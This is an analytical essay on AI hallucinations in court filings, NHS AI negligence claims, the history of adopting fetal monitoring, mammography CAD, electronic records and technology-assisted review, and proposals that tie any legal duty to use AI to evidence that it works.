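American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October, by Vaquill's count. If Texas is typical, the share of lawyers using AI only doubled between 2024 and 2026, so new users alone can't explain the increase. Lawyers may have used AI for more of their filings or checked its output less. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases, which would raise the count even if lawyers' habits had not changed.

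The quarterly count for all countries fell in 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The actual fall may be smaller, because decisions can take months to reach the database. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from November's total leaves about 940, so Charlotin seems to have added some 230 older decisions since the end of 2025, an increase of nearly a third. A smaller increase, 23%, would bring the third quarter's count up to the first quarter's.

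Calculating a failure rate requires the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, not just a count of known failures. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides 955 American entries by roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, for a rate of one in about 41,000. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that some bad citations go unnoticed. The larger problem is that most of those 40 million cases probably did not include an AI-assisted brief.

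The rate depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one case in a hundred included such a brief, there were 400,000 of them, and the rate is about one in 420. If judges also noticed and wrote about only one bad brief in ten, the rate rises to about one in 42. Nobody knows either number, so the 955 entries could reflect either a rare lapse or a common one.

The database shows that in at least several hundred American cases, a lawyer apparently filed material that she could have exposed as false by looking up the citation or reading the case. The consequences were often modest. Vaquill found that courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries, and that where the database gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour bills that much in seven and a half hours, although the damage to her reputation may do her far more harm.

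The entries provide little evidence about which tools are safer. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 listed the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and that perhaps 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. The entries also cannot be used to identify precedents that the AI left out.

Scientific publishing shows how researchers could measure a proper rate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which checked every reference whether or not anyone had complained about it. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models became widely used, and the conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932. Since the 111 million references come from more than one year, the 2025 rate must have been above 0.13%. Checks by journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of the nonexistent references.

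Someone could do the same for courts by taking a random sample of briefs from public records and looking up every citation. The Free Law Project, which Hicks writes for, already builds free tools that check AI's work against court records. Repeating the sampling each year would show whether lawyers were checking better or judges were noticing less.

### The first NHS claims

NHS Resolution's guidance on AI describes the technology as "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks hospitals to report possible claims early. It gives no figure for the AI-related claims that Sokol reported.

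Even 150 AI claims a year would be hard to notice, because they would be about 1% of new clinical negligence claims. Patients and families brought 15,236 claims in the financial year ending March 2026, the most ever, according to Legal Futures' *NHS bill for legal costs flatlines*. Harm from a faulty device may also not become apparent for several years, according to the guidance.

NHS Resolution may also find it hard to count claims involving AI. A member of the public asked it how many claims each year had software or AI as a primary cause. Its page for that request, *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)*, lists the causes named in its title but none that mentions AI. If staff record claims under those headings, a missed tumour that a doctor blames on AI could be recorded as an equipment fault or, more likely, as an ordinary failure to diagnose.

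The guidance also asks hospitals to record which version of a tool they used and why staff followed or overrode its advice. These records are meant to help hospitals defend claims. If hospitals kept them for every patient, researchers could also see how often doctors disagree with a tool and how often they are right when they do, which surveys of doctors' habits can't show.

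## Earlier technologies that were adopted before or after the evidence

It may take years to find out how well professionals check AI's work and whether their clients end up better off, but researchers already have answers for some older technologies. Maternity wards adopted electronic fetal monitoring, and American radiologists adopted software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, before there was good evidence that either helped patients. American hospitals bought electronic health records after the federal government offered them billions of dollars to do so. Lawyers were slow to adopt software that sorts documents for lawsuits, even though researchers had measured its accuracy and judges had approved it.

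### Electronic fetal monitoring

A baby that runs short of oxygen during labour can die or suffer brain damage, and changes in its heart rate can be a warning. A midwife can listen to the heartbeat at intervals, a method called intermittent auscultation. An electronic fetal monitor records the heart rate and the mother's contractions continuously as a graph.

The fetal heart rate monitor dates from the 1960s, and hospitals introduced it widely in the 1970s, according to *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the protocol for a British trial of software that helps staff interpret the monitor's graphs. The monitor became controversial in the 1980s, when researchers found that the graphs predicted a baby's condition at birth poorly. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* describes many randomised trials that followed, but by then continuous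 monitoring was already the standard of care.

Cochrane, a non-profit that reviews medical evidence, pooled 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. The relative risks below compare continuous monitoring with intermittent auscultation. A relative risk of 2 means the outcome was twice as common with continuous monitoring, and 0.5 means it was half as common.

| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Women in the trials |
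|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean birth | 1.63 | 1.29–2.07 | 18,861 |
| Forceps or vacuum birth | 1.15 | 1.01–1.33 | 18,615 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 | 32,386 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.74 | 0.97–3.11 | 13,252 |
| Death around the time of birth | 0.86 | 0.59–1.23 | 33,513 |

The figure for cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, comes from an earlier version of the review that *Reducing stillbirths* summarises. *Need for more evidence in the prevention and management of perinatal asphyxia* rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for seizures and low for caesareans and deaths.

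Continuous monitoring therefore prevents some seizures in newborns but leads to more caesareans. Suppose that, of every 1,000 women whose midwives listened at intervals, 100 had caesareans and three had babies with seizures. With continuous monitoring, there would be about 63 more caesareans and one or two fewer babies with seizures. Parents and doctors could reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

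The trials do not show that continuous monitoring prevents cerebral palsy. A large reduction is unlikely, since the confidence interval allows for at most 3%, but the estimate rests on only two trials. The evidence on deaths is even weaker, since the interval allows for anything from a 41% reduction to a 23% increase. An analysis cited in the British protocol found that continuous monitoring cut the odds of death from lack of oxygen during labour by 58% (confidence interval 2% to 83%). The largest single trial, in Dublin, found no reduction in deaths or cerebral palsy.

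Practice has changed only partly. National guidelines in the UK specify which women should have continuous monitoring, and the British protocol estimated that about 60% of women in labour fell into this group. Even a short recording when a woman arrives at hospital has little support. *Revisiting the Value of Admission Cardiotocography in Term Pregnancies* pooled five trials of such recordings and found no significant difference in babies' condition, although there were only ten deaths, too few to reveal an effect on mortality.

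A common explanation for why continuous monitoring persists is that hospitals fear lawsuits. If a baby is born with brain damage and there is no graph, the parents' lawyer can ask why nobody was watching. A mother rarely finds out that her caesarean was unnecessary, so she is unlikely to sue over it.

But a graph can also help the parents' case, because an expert witness can reread the minute-by-minute record knowing how the birth ended. The AI's alert similarly counted against the radiologist in Bernstein's experiments. Frakes and Gruber's data on military births also fit the explanation badly. If fear of lawsuits led doctors to monitor more, and monitoring led to caesareans, immunity should have reduced caesareans, but it slightly increased them. This comparison is indirect, because a ward that owns monitors probably uses them for all its patients, whether or not they can sue.

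Hospitals also have reasons unrelated to lawsuits to keep the monitors. The monitors roughly halve seizures, guidelines recommend them for many labours, and one member of staff can watch several screens at once. Fear of lawsuits plausibly contributes to their use, but researchers have not yet isolated its effect. They could do so by comparing monitoring rates before and after a change in malpractice law, as Frakes did for other procedures.

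Because continuous electronic fetal monitoring is common, an obstetrician who relies on intermittent auscultation may have to defend her choice in an American state that defines the standard of care by custom. This is true even if the birth was low-risk and the trials support her. An English obstetrician would have a stronger defence under the Bolam test, because a responsible body of opinion accepts intermittent auscultation for women who don't meet the guideline's criteria for continuous monitoring.

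### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that the early studies supporting CAD tested whether it could mark cancers on mammograms that researchers had selected. Those studies did not test whether radiologists found more cancers when they used it.

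In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002. AuntMinnie reports that radiologists used CAD for 39% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008. The higher payment was probably the main cause of the increase, but there was no comparison group, and clinics were also switching from film to digital mammography, which made CAD easier to use.

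In 2007, when CAD was already common, researchers published a study of its use in ordinary practice. It covered 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities installed CAD during that period. Afterward, those seven performed about 20% more biopsies but found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms.

Radiologists at the seven facilities seemed to catch a larger share of cancers with CAD, but the increase was not statistically significant, since only 156 of the women they screened with it had cancer. The researchers estimated that CAD led facilities to recall 157 women and biopsy 15 for each extra cancer found. Defenders of CAD could reply that this was an early version and that radiologists were still learning to use it.

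Lehman and colleagues tested that reply with 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009 and read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. They adjusted for differences between patients and repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year of using CAD.

| Measure | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities with CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
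| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In Lehman's data, unlike at the seven facilities, CAD did not increase false alarms, but it still did not help radiologists find more cancers overall. Radiologists using CAD found slightly more early cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.9 without it). Some of these would never have harmed the patient, so it is unclear how much women benefited.

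The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urged caution about this result because it came from a subgroup. Radiologists might also have used CAD for the harder mammograms, but automation bias could produce the same pattern. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to treat some kinds of visible abnormality as suspicious when the software had not marked them.

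The software also made checking tedious. Even if CAD helped radiologists catch 20% more cancers, which Lehman and colleagues called the most optimistic view, it would find one extra cancer and make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for every 1,000 women. A radiologist would have to dismiss all the false marks and still recognize the correct one.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial in England that assigned 31,057 women to different ways of reading their mammograms. The trial tested whether one radiologist using computer-aided detection (CAD) could match two radiologists, so it could not settle the American question of whether CAD helps a radiologist who would otherwise read alone.

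The unfavourable studies did not reduce the use of CAD, at least at first. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used it in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. The researchers who collected these figures had thought the studies might reduce its use. Their last survey came only a year after Lehman's paper, so they could not have seen a slower decline.

Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for computer-aided detection (CAD), and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at over $400 million a year. Even at Medicare's rate, a practice that read 20,000 mammograms a year would have received about $140,000, whether or not the software found anything. If the practice had stopped using CAD, it would have lost that income without any benefit its patients could see.

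The law could have come to require CAD without any evidence that it worked. The researchers who counted Medicare's mammograms wrote that CAD was "becoming standard practice in breast diagnosis" although its efficacy was still debated. In a state whose courts follow custom, a patient's expert witness could have cited the 74% figure against a radiologist who did not use CAD.

Although CAD failed, the newer AI in the Swedish breast-screening trial raised the number of cancers found, so not all software of this kind fails. An American clinic buying CAD in 2002 had no such trial to consult.

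### Electronic health records and the HITECH Act

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors money to adopt electronic health records and use them in specified ways, and later cut Medicare payments to those that did not. The American Hospital Association (2017) says the incentive programme cost $27 billion. Acute care hospitals received $21 billion, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

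Some hospitals were not eligible for the payments, which gave researchers a comparison group that they lacked for CAD. Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the main results:

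| Hospitals | Annual increase in adoption before the payments | Annual increase after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2% | 14.2% | 11.0 points |
| Not eligible | 0.1% | 3.3% | 3.2 points |

Adoption sped up in both groups, perhaps because the systems improved or because hospitals copied one another. If, without the payments, eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same 3.2 points a year as ineligible ones, the Act accounts for the other 7.8 points. Over the five years after the payments began, that would amount to about 39% of eligible hospitals, or some 1,660. Dividing $21 billion by 1,660 gives nearly $13 million for each hospital that would not otherwise have adopted the records.

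The estimate depends on the two groups of hospitals being comparable, and they were not entirely alike. Ineligible hospitals were adopting almost no systems before the Act and may have faced different obstacles. But the gap is so large that such differences are unlikely to explain most of it.

According to Fierce Healthcare, Adler-Milstein and Jha suggested that the Act could be a model for spreading "other valuable technologies". Using it that way would require already knowing which technologies are valuable. Their study measured whether hospitals had electronic records, not whether patients were better off or staff had more time.

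Both researchers described better care as still to come. Jha wrote that using the records to improve care was now the hard part. Adler-Milstein said that the programme might not feel like money well spent, given the many problems with the records, but that it would in a decade (by 2027), according to Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records* (2017). The incentive payments also went to the hospital, while doctors and nurses had to enter the data.

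Under HITECH, a hospital manager deciding in 2011 whether to buy electronic records knew how much the government would pay, when it would pay, and what she had to install to qualify. Competence duties are much vaguer, and penalties such as malpractice judgments are rarer. The speed of adoption under HITECH is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a duty to use AI would work. It is a better guide to what an insurer could achieve by paying for each use of an AI tool.

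### Technology-assisted review

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents the other requests. Finding them can mean reviewing millions of emails if one side is a large company. Technology-assisted review (TAR) is software that learns from a lawyer's decisions about some of the documents and predicts which of the rest are relevant. It is older than generative AI and does not write anything.

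Recall and precision measure how good such a search is. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. A search that returned every document would have 100% recall but very low precision, while one that returned a single relevant document would have 100% precision but almost no recall.

Precision is easy to measure because a lawyer can read what the search has found. To measure recall, she has to estimate how many relevant documents it left behind, which she can do by reading a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose that a company has 100,000 documents. The software selects 10,000, and lawyers who read them find that 8,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%. They then read 1,500 of the 90,000 rejected documents at random and find 30 relevant ones, or 2%. That suggests that the software missed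 about 1,800 relevant documents:

recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,800) = 82%

Because 30 is a small number, the true share of relevant documents among the rejects could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 2.8%, which puts recall between 76% and 87%. A larger sample would narrow the range. If the lawyers had skipped the sample, they would have known only that four out of five selected documents were relevant, not how many relevant documents they had missed.

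In the 1980s, David Blair and M. E. Maron asked skilled paralegals to use keyword searches to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to 51 requests in a lawsuit. The paralegals stopped when they believed they had reached 75%, but on average they had found 20%. Because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, they had little reason to think their searches were failing.

Sampling works because the relevant documents are reasonably common. It would not help the New York lawyer find the precedents that her AI assistant missed. If the assistant missed five among a million decisions, a random sample of 1,500 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

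*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared TAR with people reading every document. It used results from a 2009 competition run by the US government's standards institute, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy company, for material relevant to mock legal requests. A senior lawyer settled disagreements about what counted as relevant.

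On five requests, two teams using technology-assisted review (TAR) had an average recall of 76.7% and precision of 84.7%. Law students and professional reviewers who read the documents manually would have had a recall of 59.3% and precision of 31.7%. The difference in precision was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. The TAR teams had to read only 1.9% of the documents on average.

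The human reviewers' mistakes were rarely matters of opinion. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests, and judged that 65% were plainly relevant and only 4% were debatable. One reviewer had marked an email as irrelevant to a request about the destruction of documents, even though its sender planned to be "shredding 'till 11am".

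Grossman and Cormack studied only two of the eleven teams in the competition, choosing the two they thought most likely to show that TAR could beat people. Cormack had helped to run one of those teams. The study is good evidence that TAR done well can match or beat human review, but it doesn't show what an ordinary law firm would achieve with an ordinary product.

People also disagree about relevance, so recall depends on who judges it. In another study that Grossman and Cormack describe, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Of the documents that either team thought relevant, the two teams agreed on only 28%.

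Judges took up the research quickly. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York who had commented on a draft of the article, approved the use of TAR in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. He wrote that the aim was higher recall and precision than another method could offer, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. Grossman and Cormack reprint the passage in *Selected Court Citations*. By 2015 Peck considered it settled that courts would let parties use TAR if they wanted to.

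Courts would not make a party use technology-assisted review (TAR). Pauline Hyles sued New York City, alleging that its finance department had demoted her because of her race and national origin, and asked the court to make the city search its files with TAR rather than keywords. In his ruling in *Hyles v. City of New York*, Peck (2016) agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better than keyword searching and said he would have liked the city to use it, but he refused her request. He reasoned that the party holding the documents is best placed to choose how to search them, and that the law requires a reasonable search rather than the best one.

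Peck added that a time might come when TAR was "so widely used that it might be unreasonable" to decline it, but "[w]e are not there yet". He was already convinced that TAR worked. Reliance on common practice helped to keep a proven tool optional, and the same reliance could have made CAD compulsory before anyone had shown that CAD worked.

The *Hyles* ruling concerned what an opponent can demand and did not address negligence. A client who lost a case because her lawyer's keyword search missed a crucial email could still argue that a competent lawyer would have used TAR. Ten years later, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggested only that a solicitor might be negligent for not advising a client to consider such a tool.

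Peck's remark is one well-informed judge's impression, not a count of how many lawyers used TAR. Lawyers probably held back for several reasons. EDRM's *A Case Where TAR Wasn't Required May Be the Best Case* (2022) suggests that opponents' demands to take part in the process discourage parties from using it. The city had worried that it could not agree with Hyles's lawyers on which documents would train the software. It also had little to save, because its own salaried staff would review the documents. Some lawyers believed it was safest for a person to read everything, and Grossman and Cormack wrote their article partly to refute that belief. A firm that charges by the hour also earns less when the software leaves it only 1.9% of the documents to read.

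Sampling itself may have put some lawyers off. A lawyer who measures her recall at 76% knows that she has missed about a quarter of the relevant documents, and she may have to defend that figure. She would have no figure to defend if she searched by keyword and never sampled, even if she found far fewer of the relevant documents.

### Who paid, who bore the harm and who saw the errors

| Technology | What pushed adoption | When good evidence arrived | What it showed | Whether practice changed |
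|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal monitoring | Hope of spotting babies in danger | After it had become standard | More caesareans, fewer seizures, no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy | Partly, through guidelines on who needs it |
| CAD in mammography | Medicare's payment from 2002 | 2007 and 2015 | No more cancers found | Not by 2016 |
| Electronic health records | Payments and penalties under the HITECH Act | 2017, for adoption only | The payments worked, but their effect on care was still uncertain | Hospitals kept the records |
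| Technology-assisted review | Lower review costs | 2011, before courts approved it | Far better precision and probably no worse recall than people | Slowly |

For three of the four technologies, the speed of adoption was more closely related to payment than to evidence. Radiologists received a fee each time they used CAD, and hospitals received large payments for installing electronic records. Nobody paid lawyers extra to use TAR, which could reduce their income. *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology* reports other evidence that a separate payment for a new technology speeds its adoption. Fetal monitoring, the fourth technology, spread quickly without a comparable payment.

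The harm usually fell on someone other than the professional. Mothers had the extra caesareans, and women with healthy breasts had the extra biopsies. If a lawyer's search misses a relevant email, the loss generally falls on the opponent who asked for it, so much of the benefit of paying for a better search goes to the other side. That may explain why TAR's accuracy alone did so little to spread its use. With CAD, by contrast, the practice received the fee, while patients and insurers bore the consequences of its errors.

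Professionals could also see few of the errors. A caesarean that followed an alarming graph and produced a healthy baby looks like a success, even if the baby was never in danger. In Lehman's data, about five women in every 1,000 screened had cancer, so a radiologist who read 2,000 mammograms a year would screen about ten women with cancer. If CAD lowered the share of cancers she caught by two percentage points, as Lehman's averages suggest, she would miss one more cancer every five years. She could not detect that from her own experience, and finding it required a registry that linked hundreds of thousands of mammograms to later diagnoses.

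Generative AI combines features of all these cases. Medicare rewarded radiologists for using CAD, and banks that demand lower bills indirectly reward law firms for using AI. An invented citation is much easier to notice than a needless biopsy, but an omitted precedent is as hard to notice as a cancer that the software left unmarked. If this history is a guide, lawyers will correct invented citations fairly quickly but may leave omissions uncorrected for years.

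As far as the evidence shows, neither fetal monitoring nor CAD was first adopted because of a duty of competence. Both support the claim that professionals find it hard to give up a common practice after the evidence turns against it. They offer much weaker support for the claim that the law keeps such practices in place. Payment and habit alone could explain why CAD persisted.

### The danger of choosing famous cases

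People remember fetal monitoring and CAD largely because the evidence disappointed them. Writers have less reason to describe a tool that spread before anyone had tested it and then turned out to work. Suppose professions adopted 100 tools before good evidence arrived, and 80 proved useful. If writers describe all 20 failures but only five of the successes, a reader will conclude that early adoption fails 80% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. The same selection problem applies to surgical robots, which hospitals bought before a randomised trial.

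Wrongly ignoring a tool is harder to correct than wrongly adopting one, because there are few records of the mistake. Nobody counts the patients or clients the tool would have helped. Technology-assisted review (TAR) is well known because two researchers measured it and a judge kept writing about it. Other neglected tools may have had no such advocates.

Judgements about whether a technology was adopted too early can also depend on hindsight. In 1998, tests on selected mammograms supported CAD, and buyers could reasonably have called it proven. Its adoption looks premature now because later studies measured its results in ordinary clinics. Microsoft's tests on simulated cases could also come to look inadequate if hospital trials disappoint, or like a sound early signal if they do not.

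One example is enough to prove that a profession can keep an unhelpful tool for years. Estimating how often that happens would take a list of tools chosen without regard to their outcomes, such as every device the FDA approved in a given year or every technology for which Medicare began a separate payment. Researchers could then record when each tool became common, when the first good trial appeared and what its users did afterwards. The list would include tools that failed and disappeared as well as tools that worked without attracting attention.

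## Proposals for tying the duty to use AI to proof that it works

American clinics bought computer-aided detection (CAD) software before any trial had shown that it found more cancers in ordinary practice. Several lawyers, doctors and public bodies want that kind of proof before anyone is legally expected to use AI. Their proposals differ on who should supply the proof and who should pay when a tool causes harm.

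### Berz's two-stage test

The most detailed proposal, in Berz's *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), concerns English doctors and diagnostic software. Under her test, a doctor could be negligent for not using a tool only if a regulator had approved it and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it. NICE assesses whether treatments and devices work well enough to justify their cost. The test also requires that doctors can find out in advance what the tool is for, what data its makers trained it on and where it performs badly.

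Berz adds a second stage for each result. A doctor need not follow a recommendation unless she can understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it. A score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72" would not be enough on its own. A better display would show how much the lesion's size and growth contributed to the score, how uncertain the score is, and whether the patient differs from the people in the training data.

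Once a tool met these conditions, Berz would expect doctors to use it or explain why they had not. A doctor could say that the tool was unavailable, that the patient fell outside its intended use, or that the patient refused, but general unease about AI would not be an acceptable reason.

Berz objects to requiring doctors to use any tool that beats the average doctor, because the tool may not beat the particular doctor being sued. This seems the weakest part of her case, because English negligence law, as she explains, compares a doctor with the ordinary skilled practitioner and makes little allowance for individual talent. Her argument about test conditions is stronger. She cites research in which AI models widely used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries, and notes that such models perform poorly on unusual patients.

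A tool that is more accurate on average can also harm a minority. Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 80% of 1,000 patients, whatever their ethnic group. A tool gets 90% of 900 patients right but only 60% of the other 100, whose ethnic group hardly appears in its training data. The tool diagnoses 870 patients correctly and the doctors 800, yet it misdiagnoses 20 more people in the smaller group than the doctors do. A rule based on overall accuracy would oblige doctors to use it on everyone. Under Berz's conditions, doctors could leave the smaller group out, provided that somebody had tested the tool on that group.

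Her test would mostly keep common use from becoming a legal standard. A tool that every radiologist had bought but no independent body had assessed would not become compulsory. But Berz also writes that formal endorsement may "give way to professional custom" once doctors generally accept a tool as reliable. Many radiologists presumably thought CAD was reliable. Unless courts examined the basis for doctors' acceptance, standard-of-care drift would return.

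Berz would also have courts count secrecy against defendants. She cites *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, in which the court assessed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had skipped compulsory noise assessments. Courts could treat a hospital the same way if it kept no record of what its AI advised.

She leaves generative AI out of her analysis, so her test does not directly cover the New York lawyer's research assistant. Lawyers also have no official equivalent of NICE to endorse such a tool.

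### The cost of waiting

Patients miss benefits when doctors wait too long to adopt a good tool. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a health service that screens a million women a year could expect the same gain, but delayed the tool for two years until its makers could explain every mark it made on a scan, about 2,800 more cancers would go undetected until a later scan or until symptoms appeared. Some of these would never have caused harm, but others would have been easier to treat if found earlier.

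This objection is good against waiting for explanations but poor against waiting for trials, because researchers had to run a trial before anyone could calculate the 2,800. With CAD, a two-year delay would probably have caused few or no missed diagnoses among women.

Explanations may also help less than Berz hopes. In the CORA experiment, physicians were more likely to abandon a right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Berz concedes that explanatory displays can overwhelm doctors. She also accepts that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because they trust regulators to demand good evidence. A large trial that reported results for each group of patients might justify similar trust in AI, making explanations useful but not essential.

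However, her test limits only the duty to use AI. A hospital could still use an approved tool with its patients' consent, so the patients who lose out are those whose doctors would have adopted it only because they feared a lawsuit.

In legal services, the case for speed rests largely on people who cannot afford a lawyer. For the earlier example of a task that takes four hours by hand, a lawyer charging $400 an hour would bill $1,600 without AI, $1,000 using AI with a two-hour check, and $400 using AI with a half-hour check. A tenant with $500 could afford only the last, which leaves a 5% chance that an error survives. If regulators insisted on the longer check, he might well ask a chatbot instead and not check its answer. American conduct rules let a lawyer limit the scope of her work if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. That might cover a shorter check, but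 she would have to understand the risks well enough to explain them, and the limit would not excuse incompetent work.

Unaided work is not a safe baseline either, as the errors in the Los Angeles debt judgments show.

### Competence rules without a duty to use AI

Regulators could limit competence rules to understanding a tool and checking its output, and state expressly that nobody has to use one. The ABA's opinion and New York's court rule already come close to this, but they lack the express statement. Such a rule would remove any pressure to use AI that comes from the competence duty. A solo lawyer could then decline AI without penalty, but a large firm would still have to satisfy the banks that demand it.

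Negligence law would stay as it was, so professionals could still be held liable for not using AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that English law can resolve most disputes about AI without new legislation. A bar association could help by stating in the comments to its conduct rules that a lawyer may decline a tool whose error rate she cannot discover. Courts can treat conduct rules as evidence of what competence requires, so a client who sued her for declining the tool would have to overcome that comment.

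Medical writers have suggested a similar limit for negligence claims. *Beyond Automation*, published in October 2026, argues that failing to use an AI tool should count against a doctor only if the tool is validated, accessible, part of ordinary practice and supported by her organisation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* says a doctor could be negligent either for unreasonably ignoring a validated, widely accepted tool or for adopting a poorly validated one. To apply either test, a court would have to decide what validation is enough, such as a trial in ordinary hospitals or a published error rate for the task.

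A rule that keeps AI optional could also protect professionals who ignore a good tool for years, as many lawyers did with technology-assisted review.

### Protection for following a guideline

Practitioners would have less reason to copy their peers if the law protected those who followed a tested guideline. English judges already give some of this protection. Berz explains that a doctor who follows NICE guidance normally has strong evidence that she acted reasonably, unless the guidance is plainly flawed, and that a doctor who departs from it has to explain why. A judge may still find either doctor negligent.

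Some American legislators have proposed firmer defences. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a 2025 review of state bills, describes a California bill, SB 813, that would link a defence to compliance with certification standards. A Rhode Island bill would combine strict liability for some harms with its own defence.

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) proposes that courts presume a medical AI product was not defective if its developer met eight standards before release. One standard requires publishing failure rates for the specific model at least once a year. Another requires retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The paper acknowledges that this technique does not prevent unsupported answers or faulty reasoning. If legislators wrote this requirement into law, a developer who replaced retrieval with a better method would lose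 this protection.

Guidelines also go out of date quickly. If a committee takes two years to write one and the vendor updates its model every three months, the model will have changed eight times by publication. Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* that medical societies revise guidelines continuously, together with regulators, vendors and patients. That would help only if somebody also kept retesting the tools. A guideline that set a required result, such as a maximum share of missed tumours, would stay current longer than one that named a product or technique.

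Solo practitioners would gain most from guideline protection, because reading a guideline costs far less than testing a tool, whereas a large firm can pay for its own tests. The protection would slow drift only if it covered a radiologist who worked without a popular tool because the guideline did not recommend it, as well as one who used a recommended tool. Even then, guidelines can help keep a doubtful practice in place, as they did with fetal monitoring.

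### Approval and staged testing

A hospital or regulator can test a tool once for everyone who uses it. At five cancers per 1,000 scans, a screening programme needs 40,000 scans to see how software performs on 200 women with cancer. A hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year would take four years, but ten such hospitals pooling their results would take about five months. Shared testing is therefore the most direct answer to the claim that verification comes too late or costs too much.

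The UK government accepted a plan of this kind in 2026. It came from a commission of doctors, regulators and AI specialists set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026) compares the plan's main idea to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision, and the regulator would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed well on real patients. Monitoring would continue for as long as the device was in use.

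On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). On staged approval, it committed only to exploring the idea. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that draft guidance on how makers may change approved devices is due by December 2026, and a full timetable by spring 2027.

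Small practices would find the paperwork hardest. Berz reports that the NHS has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them legally necessary. If each step took five hours, the total would be 145 hours, which is about 17 minutes per doctor at a hospital with 500 doctors, but a GP who practises alone would have to do all of it. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a planned toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready. But the commission also suggested introducing new tools first at providers that can already show they are ready, which would favour large hospitals.

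Approval can also rest on weak evidence, as it did for CAD. Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) quotes David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, as saying that the FDA's 510(k) route, through which many devices reach the American market, does not usually require clinical data. HTN reports that in Britain the makers of many AI products place them in the lowest risk class themselves. Tools that only transcribe or summarise consultations do not count as medical devices.

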